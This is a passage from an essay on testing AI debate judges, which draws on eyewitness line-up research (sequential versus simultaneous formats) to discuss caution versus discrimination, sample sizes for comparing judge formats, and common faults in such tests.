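In the first experiment, the sequential format lowered the rates of both correct and false identifications, as greater caution would. In the second, it lowered only the rate of correct identifications, so caution can't explain the result. Wixted and Mickes found the same pattern among 348 witnesses to real crimes in Houston, with a *d*′ of 2.93 for simultaneous line-ups and 2.03 for sequential ones. Nobody knew which of the Houston suspects were guilty, so those figures depend on a model, which also had to estimate the share of line-ups that contained a guilty suspect (35%).

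The stopping rule may explain why the experiments had different results on caution, although they also differed in their videos, faces and viewing distances. If it does, "sequential line-up" has referred to two procedures with different effects, much as "sequential debate" refers to several ways of setting up an AI judge.

ROC curves can differ between formats even when the ability to judge each item is the same. The simulation in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* gave witnesses the same memory in both formats, and the curves still differed. In the sequential version, a witness with a very low threshold says yes to the first face and never sees the rest, so the hit rate falls to one in six. Similarly, a judge that hears objections one by one and stops at the first convincing one could have a worse curve because it stopped early, even if it assessed each objection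 equally well.

### When caution is the aim

Gary Wells, one of the inventors of the sequential line-up, gave a reasonable defence of it in *Eyewitness Identification* (2014). He accepted that the data supported a change in criterion, but argued that an identification from a sequential line-up was still more likely to be right, and that policymakers had to decide whether they wanted more cautious witnesses. One reason to want more caution was that mistaken identification featured in about 75% of the cases in which DNA evidence later cleared a convicted person. Another was that records of real cases suggested that witnesses picked people too readily.

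*Policy Regarding the Sequential Lineup Is Not Informed by Probative Value* (2014) counters that the police could get the same caution by using a simultaneous line-up with a stricter criterion, without losing discrimination. This argument is strong if simultaneous line-ups produce better discrimination. If the two formats are equal in this respect, it shows only that there is more than one way to make witnesses cautious.

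Field trials with real witnesses haven't settled which lineup format is better. Wells, Steblay and Dysart randomly assigned 494 witnesses in four police jurisdictions to simultaneous or sequential lineups. Palo Alto University's *Sequential Lineup Procedure Shows Advantage over Simultaneous* reports that witnesses shown sequential lineups picked people known to be innocent slightly less often. But according to the National Research Council, a later analysis of some of these cases, using indirect evidence of guilt, favoured the simultaneous format.

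Official bodies have mostly not chosen between the two formats for eyewitness identification. The National Research Council called the question "unresolved" in 2014. A U.S. Department of Justice memorandum on photo arrays notes that views on it have changed over time. The International Association of Chiefs of Police, in *Eyewitness Identification*, treats both formats as valid and does not recommend one over the other.

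A designer of AI judges has the same choice as the police, but has better tools. If a new format only makes the judge more cautious, the designer should compare it with a stricter threshold or a changed instruction in the existing format, which may take fewer resources. If wrong acceptances are the worse mistake, as they often are when verdicts serve as training rewards, the extra caution may be worth having whichever change produces it.

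### How many items a test needs

When both formats judge the same items, the items on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to show which is better. The comparison depends on the items where exactly one format gives the right verdict. Let ψ be the share of such items and δ the difference in accuracy that the designer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of items needed is about

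n = [1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

If the judge is right under only one of the two formats on 20% of items, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 1,740 items. With a difference of that size, the judge would typically be right under only the better format on about 200 items and under only the other on about 148.

| Items where only one format is right | To detect 1 point | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points |
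|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,850 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 1,740 | 630 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 2,610 | 940 |

Testing both formats on the same items saves a lot of work. With separate items, a designer comparing accuracies of 75% and 78% would need about 3,130 items for each format.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used 128 questions for each of nine tasks. If the judge was right under one turn style and wrong under the other on 20% of questions, a test on a single task could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points in accuracy, and would have detected a 3-point difference about one time in eight. They also pooled tasks of the same type. Their five tasks without a source article or images have 640 questions in total, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. They found no significant difference between turn styles, which is good evidence against a large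 effect on average accuracy but doesn't rule out an effect of a few points. The debaters wrote new arguments for each turn style, so the judge's correctness may have differed on more than 20% of questions, which would make the test less sensitive.

Measuring each type of error takes more items than measuring accuracy, because only half the items in a balanced test can produce each type. With 870 true and 870 false items, and the same 20% disagreement in each half, the smallest change in either error rate that the designer could reliably detect is a little over 4 percentage points.

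These figures assume that the items are independent. Ten debates about the same question are not, since a judge that misunderstands the question may get them all wrong. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of debates per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.3, then 1,740 debates about 174 questions provide as much information as about 470 independent ones. A designer with a fixed budget should usually add questions before adding more debates per question.

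### Signs of a faulty test

Several faults are visible from a description of the test, before anyone looks at the results:

- Particular questions always come in a particular order, as in the detective-story debates. Every question should appear in every order that makes sense.
- The correct answer always comes first, or always second.
- The debaters wrote new arguments for each condition when the test was meant to vary only what the judge sees, as happened when Kenton and colleagues (2024) reversed the answer order.
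- The prompts differ in more than the format, as in the two settings that Kim and Khashabi compared.
- One format lets the judge stop before it has seen everything. The designer should either show all the material in both formats or report the stopping rule as part of what changed.
- The results give accuracy without the direction of the errors. On a balanced test, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones scores 70%. So does a judge that accepts 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the two would have very different effects as a source of training rewards.
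- The researchers report "no significant difference" without giving the smallest difference they could have detected, or they count debates as if each one were a separate question.
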